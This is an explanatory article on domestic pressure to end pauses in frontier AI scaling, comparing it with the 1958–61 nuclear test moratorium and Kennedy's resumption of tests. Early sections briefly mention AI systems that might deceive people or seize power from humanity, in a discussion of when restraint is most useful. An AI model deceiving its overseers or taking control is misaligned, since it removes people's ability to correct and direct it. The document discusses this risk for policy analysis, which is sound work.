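# Domestic commercial and political pressure to resume frontier AI scaling

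## What it means to hold back frontier AI, and who can end it

Domestic pressure to resume frontier AI scaling comes from people inside a company or country who push its leaders to end a hold on more capable artificial intelligence. They include investors, sales managers, employees, security officials, legislators and voters. Such holds became a practical matter in 2026, when leading AI companies began to delay some of their own work. Governments and scientists had halted dangerous work long before, most famously in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61.

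A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings learns to predict text and other data. It repeatedly guesses the next fragment, and software compares each guess with the real fragment and adjusts the settings slightly to improve the guess. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software and receives a reward for completing them well, which makes the successful behaviour more likely.

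Scaling means making models more capable with more computing power, more data and better methods. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, includes a guess that everything other than computing power (better algorithms, cleaner data, cleverer prompting) had driven about half of the progress of the preceding five years. A company that stops its biggest training runs may therefore still be scaling by improving its data and methods.

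### Where to hold, and why there

Restraint, in the broadest sense, is any decision not to build or release a more capable system when one could. The usual argument for it is that safety research needs time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in particular about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that this had begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

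He also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show the faults researchers want to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

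Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gives a more exact version of this idea in *AI for AI safety*. He describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety research, risk assessment and society's ability to slow down, but could not feasibly take power from humanity, given the precautions around them. If society can delay for only a limited time, he argues, it does best to delay in this range, because AI labour then goes into the safety work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reflects the same preference for slowing down late, when the models are both more dangerous and more useful.

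Carlsmith raises several doubts about his own proposal. The sweet spot, in which AI can help radically but cannot yet seize control, may not exist, since both abilities could arrive together. Developers might also pass through it too quickly to benefit, or fail to get useful work out of the models. He concedes that people who race towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment invite scepticism about that promise, and that early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving everyone practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a more cautious plan to halt progress before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research.

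A model at the sweet spot, good enough to transform safety research, is probably also good enough to transform a great deal of paid work. The hold would therefore come just when the withheld product was worth most commercially.

### Pauses, pacing and moratoriums

A pause completely stops a named activity, such as training one model, for a time or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the improvement of capabilities without stopping development. A moratorium is a pause that a government or a profession declares publicly. Daniel Eth, a researcher quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine.

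A pause can be the strictest form of a rule that limits the pace of AI development. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could make companies use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers. If 70 per cent went to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100 per cent, frontier training would stop.

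People who want slower AI progress disagree about how to achieve it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

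What a pause stops matters as much as how long it lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports a six-week delay to one pretraining run at Anthropic. Lifland's modelling suggests that such a delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days if other research continues. A rule that kept every new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These numbers come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate.

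### How a hold ends

Resumption is the restart of a paused activity, whatever the reason. A hold expires when its stated term runs out, but it can also end when the parties meet the conditions they set, such as passing a security test. Abandonment is resumption before either happens, such as halfway through a fixed term.

Telling these apart depends on the wording of the promise, which is often poor. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They added that developers should build powerful systems only once confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. *Against Coercion* (2026) recounts that no pause followed. If the laboratories had paused and restarted in month seven, they would have honoured the six-month term but quite possibly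 broken the condition about confidence.

A promise to hold back frontier AI can also include conditions for ending it. If a government promises to hold back only as long as its rival does, it can resume once the rival restarts without breaking that promise. A leader who announces a hold without specifying a duration or conditions also breaks no promise by ending it, though critics may well say the leader has abandoned the hold.

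### The groups with a lever

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that different parties hold the abilities to build and check frontier AI and the authority to stop it. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. The means of ending a hold are just as widely divided among different parties.

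| Group | Lever | How it can end a hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors and lenders | Capital | Withhold the next round of money, or offer it on worse terms |
| Managers | Sales targets | Show the board which customers it is losing, and press for a release date |
| Employees | Resignation | Leave for a rival that is still building |
| Security officials | Classified advice | Tell leaders in private that a rival state is catching up |
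| Legislators | Law and budgets | Fund a restart, or legislate against the hold |
| Voters and candidates | Votes | Remove a leader, or make removal look likely |

Some of these groups use their own terms. Managers and investors often talk about annualised revenue, which is recent revenue, usually from one month, scaled up to a full year. One weak month therefore makes the whole year look weak. A company that plans to sell shares to the public in the United States first files an S-1 with the securities regulator, and from then on it also has to explain a hold to prospective shareholders. A security hawk is an official, legislator or adviser who believes that slowing down gives a rival state a dangerous advantage. When hawks rely on classified material, outsiders can't check it.

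Capital gets the most attention. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. They conclude that the companies cannot slow down because of this money. That seems too strong. The figure shows how much Anthropic has staked on growth, but it isn't evidence that any investor demanded anything, and a company can use rented computers to run its existing models for customers.

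All of these levers can also support restraint. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the kind of pressure this table describes.

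### A promise that stops being worth keeping

A hold can fail even without outside pressure, for a reason the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that always does what is best in the current situation can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, even if its goals never change and it knows the effects of its actions. This happens because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

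Their simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, and nobody would if people believed the government would never pay for dams. But once the houses are built, protecting them is the best choice. Builders know this, so they build anyway, and the army engineers then put up levees.

In formal terms, let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ be the government's policies, $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the decisions of everyone else, and $S$ the objective that the government wants to maximise. A policy is *consistent* if each $\pi_t$ maximises $S$, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that later governments will choose in the same way. With two periods, and with $X_1$ and $X_2$ describing how people respond to policy, a government that waits until period 2 to choose $\pi_2$ solves

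$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A government that could commit itself in period 1 would add one more term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This term is the effect of the *expected* period-2 policy on what people do in period 1. By period 2 people have already made those decisions, so the term drops out and the best policy changes. Economists call this time inconsistency.

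Suppose a firm promises not to train its next model for 12 months. The hold costs it $10 million a month in lost sales (all figures here are invented). At the end of month 6, cautious customers, who believe the firm will keep its promise, sign binding contracts worth $90 million to the firm. The safety work done during the hold is worth $50 million, but only if it runs for the full 12 months.

| | Value seen from day one | Value still to come at the end of month 6 |
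| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete the 12 months | 90 + 50 − 120 = 20 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Never start, or restart now | 0 | 0 |

On day one, the full hold is worth 20 to the firm, so its promise is sincere. By the end of month 6, the customers have signed and the firm cannot recover the 60 it has already lost. Finishing the hold would now cost the firm 10 more than it would bring in, so the firm prefers to restart, even though everything has gone as it expected.

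Customers can do this arithmetic too. If they foresee the restart they don't sign, the full hold is then worth 50 − 120 = −70, and the firm never begins. So the firm itself would gain from tying its hands, and any penalty above 10 for an early restart is enough. (The temptation is also brief in this example. At the end of month 7 the remaining cost is down to 50, and after that the firm would rather finish.)

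Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that make any deviation obvious, and procedures that delay changes to those rules, for example by two years, except in emergencies. They insisted that the problem does not come from short-sightedness, stupidity or ill will. It also differs from a change in circumstances, such as a competitor's new model raising the firm's losses from 10 a month to 20. That would give the firm a new reason to restart, and the original promise might not have been worth making.

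### Bargaining at two tables

Many holds also depend on a foreign rival. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described a leader in such a bargain as playing a two-level game. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and legislators, agencies and interest groups at another, and a move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other.

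Any deal needs ratification at home, which Putnam defines as any approval or cooperation the deal requires there, formal or not. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would gain enough domestic support in a straight yes-or-no vote. The two sides can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set helps a negotiator get better terms ("I could never get it accepted at home"), but if it is too small, no deal is possible. Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which the leader wants to keep it but can't get enough support at home. He intended the theory to apply to organisations generally, so it also fits a chief executive who arranges a joint slowdown with rival laboratories and then has to face investors.

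The less people at home fear having no agreement, the smaller the win-set. Security hawks who think their country can win a race therefore shrink it, because they see little harm in having no deal. How much this matters depends on what the rival would do. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a hypothetical example in which the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. You do better to race if the rival races, but you may well do better to hold back if the rival does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

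In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends heavily on what it believes about the other. Advisers who persuade a leader that the rival will race regardless can therefore cause the race they predict. But they may also be right, since, as Carlsmith notes, a government that doesn't believe in the danger might race whatever anyone else did.

### Four questions, and the trouble with timing

Four questions make it possible to compare one hold with another:

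- What exactly did the leader promise, and for how long or until when?
- Who pressed for an end, and with which lever?
- What event triggered the restart?
- Had the parties met the stated conditions, as originally worded?

The answers can show that pressure came before a restart, but timing alone can't show that the pressure caused it. A single event may produce both the pressure and the restart. Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume nuclear testing, for example, followed domestic calls for testing, but it also came after the Soviet Union had resumed its own tests. Lobbyists may also speak up because they can see that a hold is about to end anyway.

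The leader may also have wanted the restart all along. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra government spending and tax cuts under what looked like foreign pressure. According to Putnam, Schmidt privately favoured the policy and "let himself be pushed" into it, and only his closest advisers suspected this. Presidents and chief executives can let generals or shareholders push them in the same way, and Putnam warns that a negotiator may choose to break an agreement and then claim to have been forced to. He also argues that the governments at Bonn would probably not have changed course without the summit, but admits that this is hard to establish because it concerns something that didn't happen.

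Better evidence would be a record of what the leader wanted before the pressure began, or a decision that visibly changed afterward. Cases where the same groups pushed just as hard and the hold survived are also useful, because they show that pressure of that strength isn't always enough.

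## The nuclear test moratorium and Kennedy's decision to resume, 1958–1962

Between early November 1958 and the end of August 1961, nobody detected a nuclear test by the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. The three countries had stopped voluntarily, without a treaty, while their diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban. President John F. Kennedy ordered American tests on 5 September 1961, four days after the Soviet Union restarted, but people in Washington had been pressing him to resume for months. The State Department has since published many of the secret papers his advisers wrote that summer, and they show fairly well what he intended before the Soviet announcement.

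### A one-year pause that lost its end date

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the testing pause in 1958, after a large series of American tests and a successful meeting of American and Soviet technical experts. It was to last one year and could be renewed. The Defense Department opposed it, as did the British government and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed and tested American nuclear weapons. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a study of public opinion and arms control, attributes the decision to Eisenhower's growing support for a ban and the State Department's concern about opinion abroad. American public opinion was against the pause.

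The case for a ban rested on the claim that instruments could detect underground explosions from their seismic waves. Eisenhower's science advisers had told him this, but not that the conclusion came from a single series of tests. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California then showed that detection was much harder. Livermore's scientists had an obvious interest in more tests, but the scientists who advised Kennedy in 1961 also thought the Soviet Union could hide small underground explosions.

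Eisenhower extended the pause in August 1959, against the wishes of the military and the Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* and *U.S. News and World Report* had already begun to criticise it. Nelson Rockefeller, a Republican presidential contender, called for underground tests, and the former president Harry Truman, Senator Henry Jackson and the defence expert Paul Nitze backed him. At the end of December, after Soviet delegates had bitterly attacked American scientists at the technical talks, Eisenhower declared the moratorium over and the United States free to resume. He promised only to give notice first and, by Graham's account, to hold off while the talks made progress. From January 1960, then, the American pause had no end date and very little promise behind it. (The Soviet government had undertaken in 1959 not to test again unless the Western powers did.)

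During the 1960 campaign, Kennedy wrote to Thomas Murray, a former atomic energy commissioner, that he would make another serious attempt at a treaty. If it became clear that he couldn't get one "within a reasonable period of time", he would consider underground tests. He didn't say how long that was. After the election, Eisenhower advised him to resume testing.

### Who wanted tests in 1961

By April 1961 the Geneva talks had stalled again. The Soviet Union wanted inspections run by a council of one Soviet, one Western and one neutral member, which could act only if all three agreed. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, described the resulting problem in a paper that appears in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. Every further month of talks prolonged a testing pause that nobody could verify, and American officials had said they would never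 accept such a pause indefinitely. McCloy thought a plan to test might be the only way to get an agreement, since the Soviet Union had no reason to accept inspectors while the United States was already refraining from tests without them.

He also listed the disadvantages of resuming tests. The United States would take the blame for renewing the arms race and find it harder to talk other countries out of acquiring the bomb. Open testing by both sides would also give the Soviet Union a chance to catch up where it was behind, without the trouble and risk of cheating.

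The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted tests from the start. In early March they told Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, that the military had an "urgent" need for data on the effects of nuclear weapons, according to the notes printed with *Memorandum From the President’s Adviser on Disarmament (McCloy) to President Kennedy*. McNamara took their side, arguing in July in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament* that without tests the United States could lose confidence in the weapons it already had. He also expected that if both the United States and the Soviet Union tested, the advances would matter more to the United States.

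The Atomic Energy Commission's new chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, supported a test ban, but three of the five commissioners did not. Seaborg asked Kennedy for measures short of a restart, such as permission for larger laboratory explosions and some preparation of the test sites so that tests could resume sooner if the president decided on them. In August Kennedy agreed to raise the laboratory limit from the equivalent of ten pounds of TNT to one ton. Harold Brown, who had just moved from running Livermore to running research at the Pentagon, spoke more directly for the weapons laboratories. Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous physicist, also favoured tests.

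In Congress the pressure came mainly through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members, drawn from both houses, oversaw the nuclear programme. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, later recalled at one of its hearings that the committee had been "trying so hard" to build the case for resumption. The White House took this pressure seriously. When McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, passed on one of McCloy's papers to Kennedy in March, he told him that the paper was really aimed at the committee.

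Opinion polls leaned the same way for most of the period. The results below come from Graham's collection. For the first three polls of 1961, he reports only that a "majority" or "consensus" supported tests, meaning between 50 and 69 per cent.

| Date | Poll | Question, in brief | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Should the government make its scheduled hydrogen bomb tests or cancel them? | Make them 62%, cancel 24% |
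| March 1960 | Minnesota | Would it be a good or a poor idea to start nuclear tests again this year? | Good 28%, poor 51% |
| January 1961 | Minnesota | No treaty has been signed. Should the US resume tests this year? | 50–69% for resuming |
| June 1961 | Gallup, national | There is no permanent agreement. Should the US resume tests at this time? | 50–69% for resuming |
| July 1961 | Minnesota | Same as January | 50–69% for resuming |
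| September 1961 | Minnesota | Do you approve of the US testing again after Russia did? | Approve 89% |
| November 1961 | Iowa | Should the US resume tests in the atmosphere? | Yes 55%, no 32% |
| April 1962 | Iowa | Same as November | Yes 61%, no 23% |

So even before the Soviet Union resumed testing, most people wanted the United States to test. Graham argues that this weakened Kennedy, who could have resisted the military more easily with public support. That is plausible, but I would not rely heavily on these numbers alone.

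The Minnesota and Iowa polls each covered a single state, and the questions in the first half of 1961 first reminded people that the talks had produced no treaty, which may have encouraged some to say yes. Testing was also a low priority for most people. In December 1961, only 3 per cent of Minnesotans named atomic tests as the problem they wanted Congress to deal with first. Kennedy's approval rating averaged 75 per cent during the moratorium, and Graham himself thinks that popular presidents can defy a bare majority, at least for a while.

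Kennedy also had advisers who wanted to wait. According to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's digest of the published papers, both he and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings about ending the moratorium. The American mission to the United Nations expected resuming tests to damage the country's standing, and its head, Adlai Stevenson, openly criticised nuclear tests.

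The first proposed deadline passed. On 2 May, Arthur Dean, the American negotiator at Geneva, suggested sending Khrushchev a letter, waiting for a reply and then perhaps announcing tests by about 15 June. Seaborg described the meeting in his journal, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. Kennedy said the government might announce that it had evidence of Soviet tests. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), replied that he couldn't rule out such tests but doubted they were happening, because of the risk to the Soviet Union. The Air Force disagreed. Kennedy seems to have already understood that resuming tests would be much easier if the Soviet Union had done so first.

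In mid-May, Kennedy's advisers drafted a letter for him to send to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister. The draft, included in *Memorandum from McCloy to Bundy, May 16*, stated that the United States should be ready to resume testing if Kennedy reached no understanding with Khrushchev and the Soviet position at Geneva stayed much the same. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in early June and made no progress on a ban. Kennedy still didn't resume testing, and asked a panel of scientists to assess how valuable the tests were.

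### The Panofsky panel

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky chaired the panel. Its members included Norris Bradbury and John Foster, who ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, as well as Hans Bethe, whose work had supported the optimistic view of detection in 1958. They gave Kennedy their preliminary findings on 21 July.

The panel could not tell whether the Soviet Union had been testing in secret. There had been some suspicious activity, but it was equally consistent with other technical work. In the summary that opens the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the members compared what would happen in three situations:

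- If neither country tested, the United States would keep some of its technical lead for some time.
- If the Soviet Union tested secretly and the United States held back, the Soviet Union could take the lead after as little as three to four years of extensive tests.
- If both tested, they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon.

The panel then assessed the weapons that supporters of testing talked about most. The neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill mainly through radiation, could not enter the stockpile before 1965 on the most optimistic estimate, and delaying tests by a year or two would hardly change that. The main problem with Nike-Zeus, the planned missile defence, was cost, because an enemy could add missiles and decoys more cheaply than the United States could shoot them down. Testing would help make warheads lighter for the same explosive power, allowing smaller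 and more mobile missiles.

A long halt would therefore slow American military progress. But the panel found none of the tests under discussion urgent enough to make "a reasonable delay" in deciding critical, so Kennedy could decide mainly on political grounds.

The Joint Chiefs replied that the report contained many inaccuracies but did not specify them, and Panofsky told Kennedy that he therefore couldn't answer them. Bundy, in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy, August 8*, called the Chiefs' paper "very bad". Brown gave a better reply in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, pointing out that the Soviet Union might already have had nearly three years of secret tests, in which case the period the panel was considering had begun in 1958. He found the technical case for tests stronger than the panel had, and said the Pentagon favored resuming underground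 tests "as soon as it is politically expedient". Yet he agreed that waiting a few more months was unlikely to matter much.

By early August the experts disagreed less than the tone of their letters suggests. The Joint Chiefs and General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wanted to resume promptly unless there were overwhelming political reasons to wait. But Bundy told Kennedy that nobody saw much net advantage in testing before the end of 1961. He thought the choice was between resuming in early 1962 and waiting up to another year or two.

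### The plan of 27 July

Kennedy had by then agreed a plan with Dean, which Bundy (1961) recorded the next day in *Memorandum by the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Dean would go back to Geneva in late August for "one last try" and come home after about a week if he got nowhere. Kennedy would then announce that Soviet folly had made a workable treaty impossible, and take up disarmament at the United Nations. At some suitable point he "may" authorise stand-by preparations for tests, which would begin no earlier than 1962. Officials would keep the preparations as quiet as possible. If the news leaked, they would tell reporters that the preparations were only stand-by.

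This is the best evidence of what Kennedy intended before the Soviet announcement. He expected the talks to fail, and the plan covers in detail only what he would do after they failed. He had also ruled out tests in 1961 and had not decided to hold them in 1962.

The National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, discussed the Panofsky report on 8 August. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not object to a reasonable delay, depending on what "reasonable" meant. He worried that the United States would discover that the Soviet Union already had a serious new weapon. McCloy advised waiting until 1962 because the UN General Assembly was about to meet. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy said that the United States "should clearly resume testing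 fairly soon", but that the UN problem was serious.

That sounds firmer than the July plan, but Bundy wrote up these minutes only on 5 September, the day Kennedy ordered tests, and he may have worded them more firmly in hindsight. Other papers from August are consistent with a government that was preparing to test but had not yet decided to. Kennedy talked to Seaborg about preparing for tests before any decision to hold them, and the State Department's *August 1961* list of documents includes an 18 August memorandum from Dean to McCloy on a possible announcement of resumption. Dean went back to Geneva on 24 August.

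### The decision in Moscow

Khrushchev had already decided to resume testing, and he told a meeting of Soviet nuclear scientists so on 10 July. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note objecting that new tests would chiefly benefit the United States and would endanger the test-ban talks and disarmament. Sakharov later recalled that Khrushchev responded with an angry speech about scientists who meddled in politics. The meeting was 11 days before Panofsky's panel reported to Kennedy and 17 days before Kennedy agreed his plan with Dean, so Khrushchev cannot have been reacting to either.

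Khrushchev's reasons are harder to establish. McCloy told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had mentioned pressure from the Soviet military on strategic matters and had described 100-megaton bombs as an economical use of his large rockets. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.) This account is second-hand, and Khrushchev may have been citing his generals as a bargaining tactic, as Putnam's account of two-level games would predict. But the Panofsky panel had independently concluded that the Soviet Union probably had a strong incentive to test, especially if it wanted smaller, more mobile missiles. George Kistiakowsky, a panel member who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, believed that the Soviets were eager to test and that they hoped the Americans would go first.

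Soviet officials publicly gave several reasons for the tests. On 9 September, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over his proposed German peace treaty. In November the chief Soviet negotiator at Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that the United States had been ahead in weapons and the Soviet Union couldn't let it stay ahead. Earlier in the year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Tsarapkin had also complained that the Western powers were ignoring French tests and benefiting from the results. France had never joined the moratorium. If the "Western powers" in the Soviet promise of 1959 included France, Khrushchev could argue that the West had already released him from that promise.

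### Six days in September

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, according to the notes to *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*. The next day Stevenson (1961), in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*, advised Kennedy to give neutral countries a day or two to react. He wanted Kennedy to ask Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, whether India still thought that any state which resumed tests would bear the main responsibility for the consequences. He then wanted to take the matter to the UN Security Council, possibly on 7 September.

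The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. By the next day, according to the Press Association, well-informed officials in Washington thought Kennedy would probably decide early the following week to resume American tests. On 3 September, he and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on tests in the atmosphere. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American tests underground and in laboratories, where they would produce no fallout.

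Graham regards the offer as purely public diplomacy. The timing gives his view some support, since Kennedy ordered underground tests four days before Khrushchev rejected the offer. But the offer covered only atmospheric tests, so the order didn't contradict it, and a similar limit became the basis of the 1963 treaty.

The United States exploded a small device under Nevada on 15 September. Kennedy said his country had been "forced reluctantly" into this step by the Soviet Union, in a statement quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. In April the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that a first test would take about ten weeks to arrange. This one took ten days, so some of the work had probably begun before the order.

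Strictly speaking, the United States did not abandon the moratorium when it resumed testing. Eisenhower's fixed term had run out in 1959, Kennedy gave ten days' notice, and he had held to his campaign promise of a serious attempt at a treaty through more than five months of talks. Critics could still have called the attempt half-hearted, since nobody had defined a reasonable period for the talks.

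### Back into the atmosphere

Underground tests did not satisfy the people who had pressed for a restart, who argued that they were slow, expensive and limited to small explosions, and that some weapons effects could be studied only in the open air. On 9 October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, asked Kennedy to approve a comprehensive programme, according to the State Department's *October 1961* list of documents. Time's *The Atom* reported that Holifield and Senator Clinton Anderson, the two senior Democrats on the Joint Committee, called for atmospheric tests. Senator Thomas Dodd demanded a crash programme to develop the neutron bomb.

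Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, disagreed, writing in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that he saw no critical need for atmospheric tests. He relied on the Panofsky panel, which had found that testing only underground would make some tests harder and more expensive but would not seriously limit the range of weapons the country could develop.

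The argument then changed because the Soviet Union had exploded about 50 devices in the autumn, one of them with a force of more than 55 megatons. A committee under Bethe analysed the results, and Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* treated its report as the main reason for Kennedy's move towards new tests. Baldwin (1962), in *Debate on New Atom Tests Splits Top U.S. Officials*, reported that experts now thought Soviet warheads had about as much explosive power for their weight as American ones. John McCone, the new director of the CIA, described the Soviet progress in considerably stronger terms than Bethe's committee had, but he was not a neutral judge, as he had favoured tests when he headed the Atomic Energy Commission under Eisenhower.

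In early February 1962, Baldwin listed Teller, the Joint Chiefs, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Joint Committee and McCone as supporters of atmospheric tests. He listed Wiesner, Stevenson, the State Department and, apparently, most of Kennedy's special assistants as opponents. According to the State Department's summary, however, Rusk had come to think that national security depended on the tests, so his department was less firmly opposed than Baldwin's list implies. Baldwin wrote that people in Washington expected Kennedy to let the preparations continue, but thought he might still postpone or cancel the tests at the last moment.

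Britain had some power to delay the tests because Kennedy wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific. He worried that an atmospheric test inside the United States would bring bad press. Macmillan didn't think the West had to copy the Soviet Union. Before he agreed, he asked what the tests were for, and he wanted any announcement to come with a new disarmament proposal.

Public opinion moved more slowly than it had in September. Gallup found more people against atmospheric tests than for them in November 1961, a narrow lead for tests in January 1962, and a clear majority for them by March. The Iowa poll had already found a majority in favour in November, so the national swing may partly reflect differences between the polls. Either way, Kennedy ordered the preparations while national opinion was still divided.

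Kennedy announced his decision on 2 March 1962, citing the Soviet tests and American security. He was open to calling off the tests if the Soviet Union accepted a firm treaty first. Truman approved, and Realtime1960s' *Truman Says Kennedy on the Right Track with Nuclear Test Policy* quotes him as adding that the country should never have stopped testing. The first explosion took place near Christmas Island on 25 April, and the series ran until 3 November.

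The Joint Chiefs had asked in 1961 for tests of many stockpiled weapons, but by Baldwin's account the guidelines appeared to confine the series to experiments and new designs, and to limit the number of tests, their total yield and the fallout. Seaborg had recommended leaving out the stockpile tests. At the April meeting that approved the series, someone noted that everyone except the president seemed to think radiation in milk was "no real problem".

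### Three explanations against the dates

Domestic pressure may have been enough to end the moratorium whatever the Soviet Union did. The National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified documents, leans towards this view, attributing the end of the moratorium to pressures for tests on both sides of the Cold War. The best evidence for it is the July plan, along with Kennedy's remark on 8 August. But the Joint Chiefs had been pressing for tests since March, and in that time Kennedy had let Dean's June date and the failure in Vienna pass without ordering tests, then pushed the earliest tests into 1962. He might have postponed the decision again. From the papers, American tests in 1962 look likely but not certain.

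The secret papers may also understate the domestic pressure. Bundy's briefing for the August meeting dealt with politics abroad and left politics at home to Kennedy: "I doubt if you need any help on the national side." Presidents do not usually explain their electoral worries in memoranda to the Joint Chiefs, so Graham's argument about public opinion can't be dismissed because the papers rarely mention it. The argument has another weakness, though. Neither Kennedy's pollster nor his security staff understood the polls well, and they didn't realise that the public disliked a one-sided halt but strongly supported a treaty that bound both countries.

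Another explanation is that the Soviet tests were decisive. They clearly determined when Kennedy resumed testing. On 30 August his plan allowed no American tests for at least four months. Six days later he ordered them, when nothing had changed in Washington except the news from Moscow.

For the underground tests, though, the papers better fit a third account, in which the Soviet Union removed the last serious argument against a step that Kennedy's government had half prepared. By August his advisers agreed that the United States could safely wait a few months but would lose something by waiting for years. They held back because of the political damage that resuming first would do at the United Nations and among neutral countries. Once the Soviet Union had resumed first, that concern mostly disappeared. Stevenson's advice of 31 August dealt with how to exploit the Soviet Union's embarrassment,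 and even he asked for a delay of only about a week.

The Soviet tests were, however, decisive in Kennedy's decision to resume atmospheric testing in 1962, because they created most of the domestic pressure to which he gave way. The July 1961 plan contained no atmospheric tests, and on 8 August Lemnitzer said that the Joint Chiefs were not currently asking for them. The Panofsky panel had found that the country could manage without them. By February 1962 the Joint Chiefs, the Atomic Energy Commission and the secretary of state all wanted them, citing what the Soviet Union had learned from its own series. Wiesner still believed that the United States could safely have tested only underground.

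## How test limits were restored and kept, 1963 to today

The atmospheric tests that Kennedy ordered in 1962 ended that November. Less than nine months later, on 25 July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow agreed to ban such tests. They had first tried to ban all nuclear tests, but could not settle their long-standing dispute over how to monitor underground explosions. The Limited Test Ban Treaty therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect much more reliably. The treaty still needed two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had pressed for tests since early 1961, could have made those votes very hard to get.

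### Four safeguards and a Senate vote

The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated their position in August 1963, in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They could accept a treaty if it left the Soviet Union with no important lead that the United States couldn't overcome, if cheating would do little harm, and if withdrawal was easy. A treaty that failed either of the first two conditions had to offer compensating advantages.

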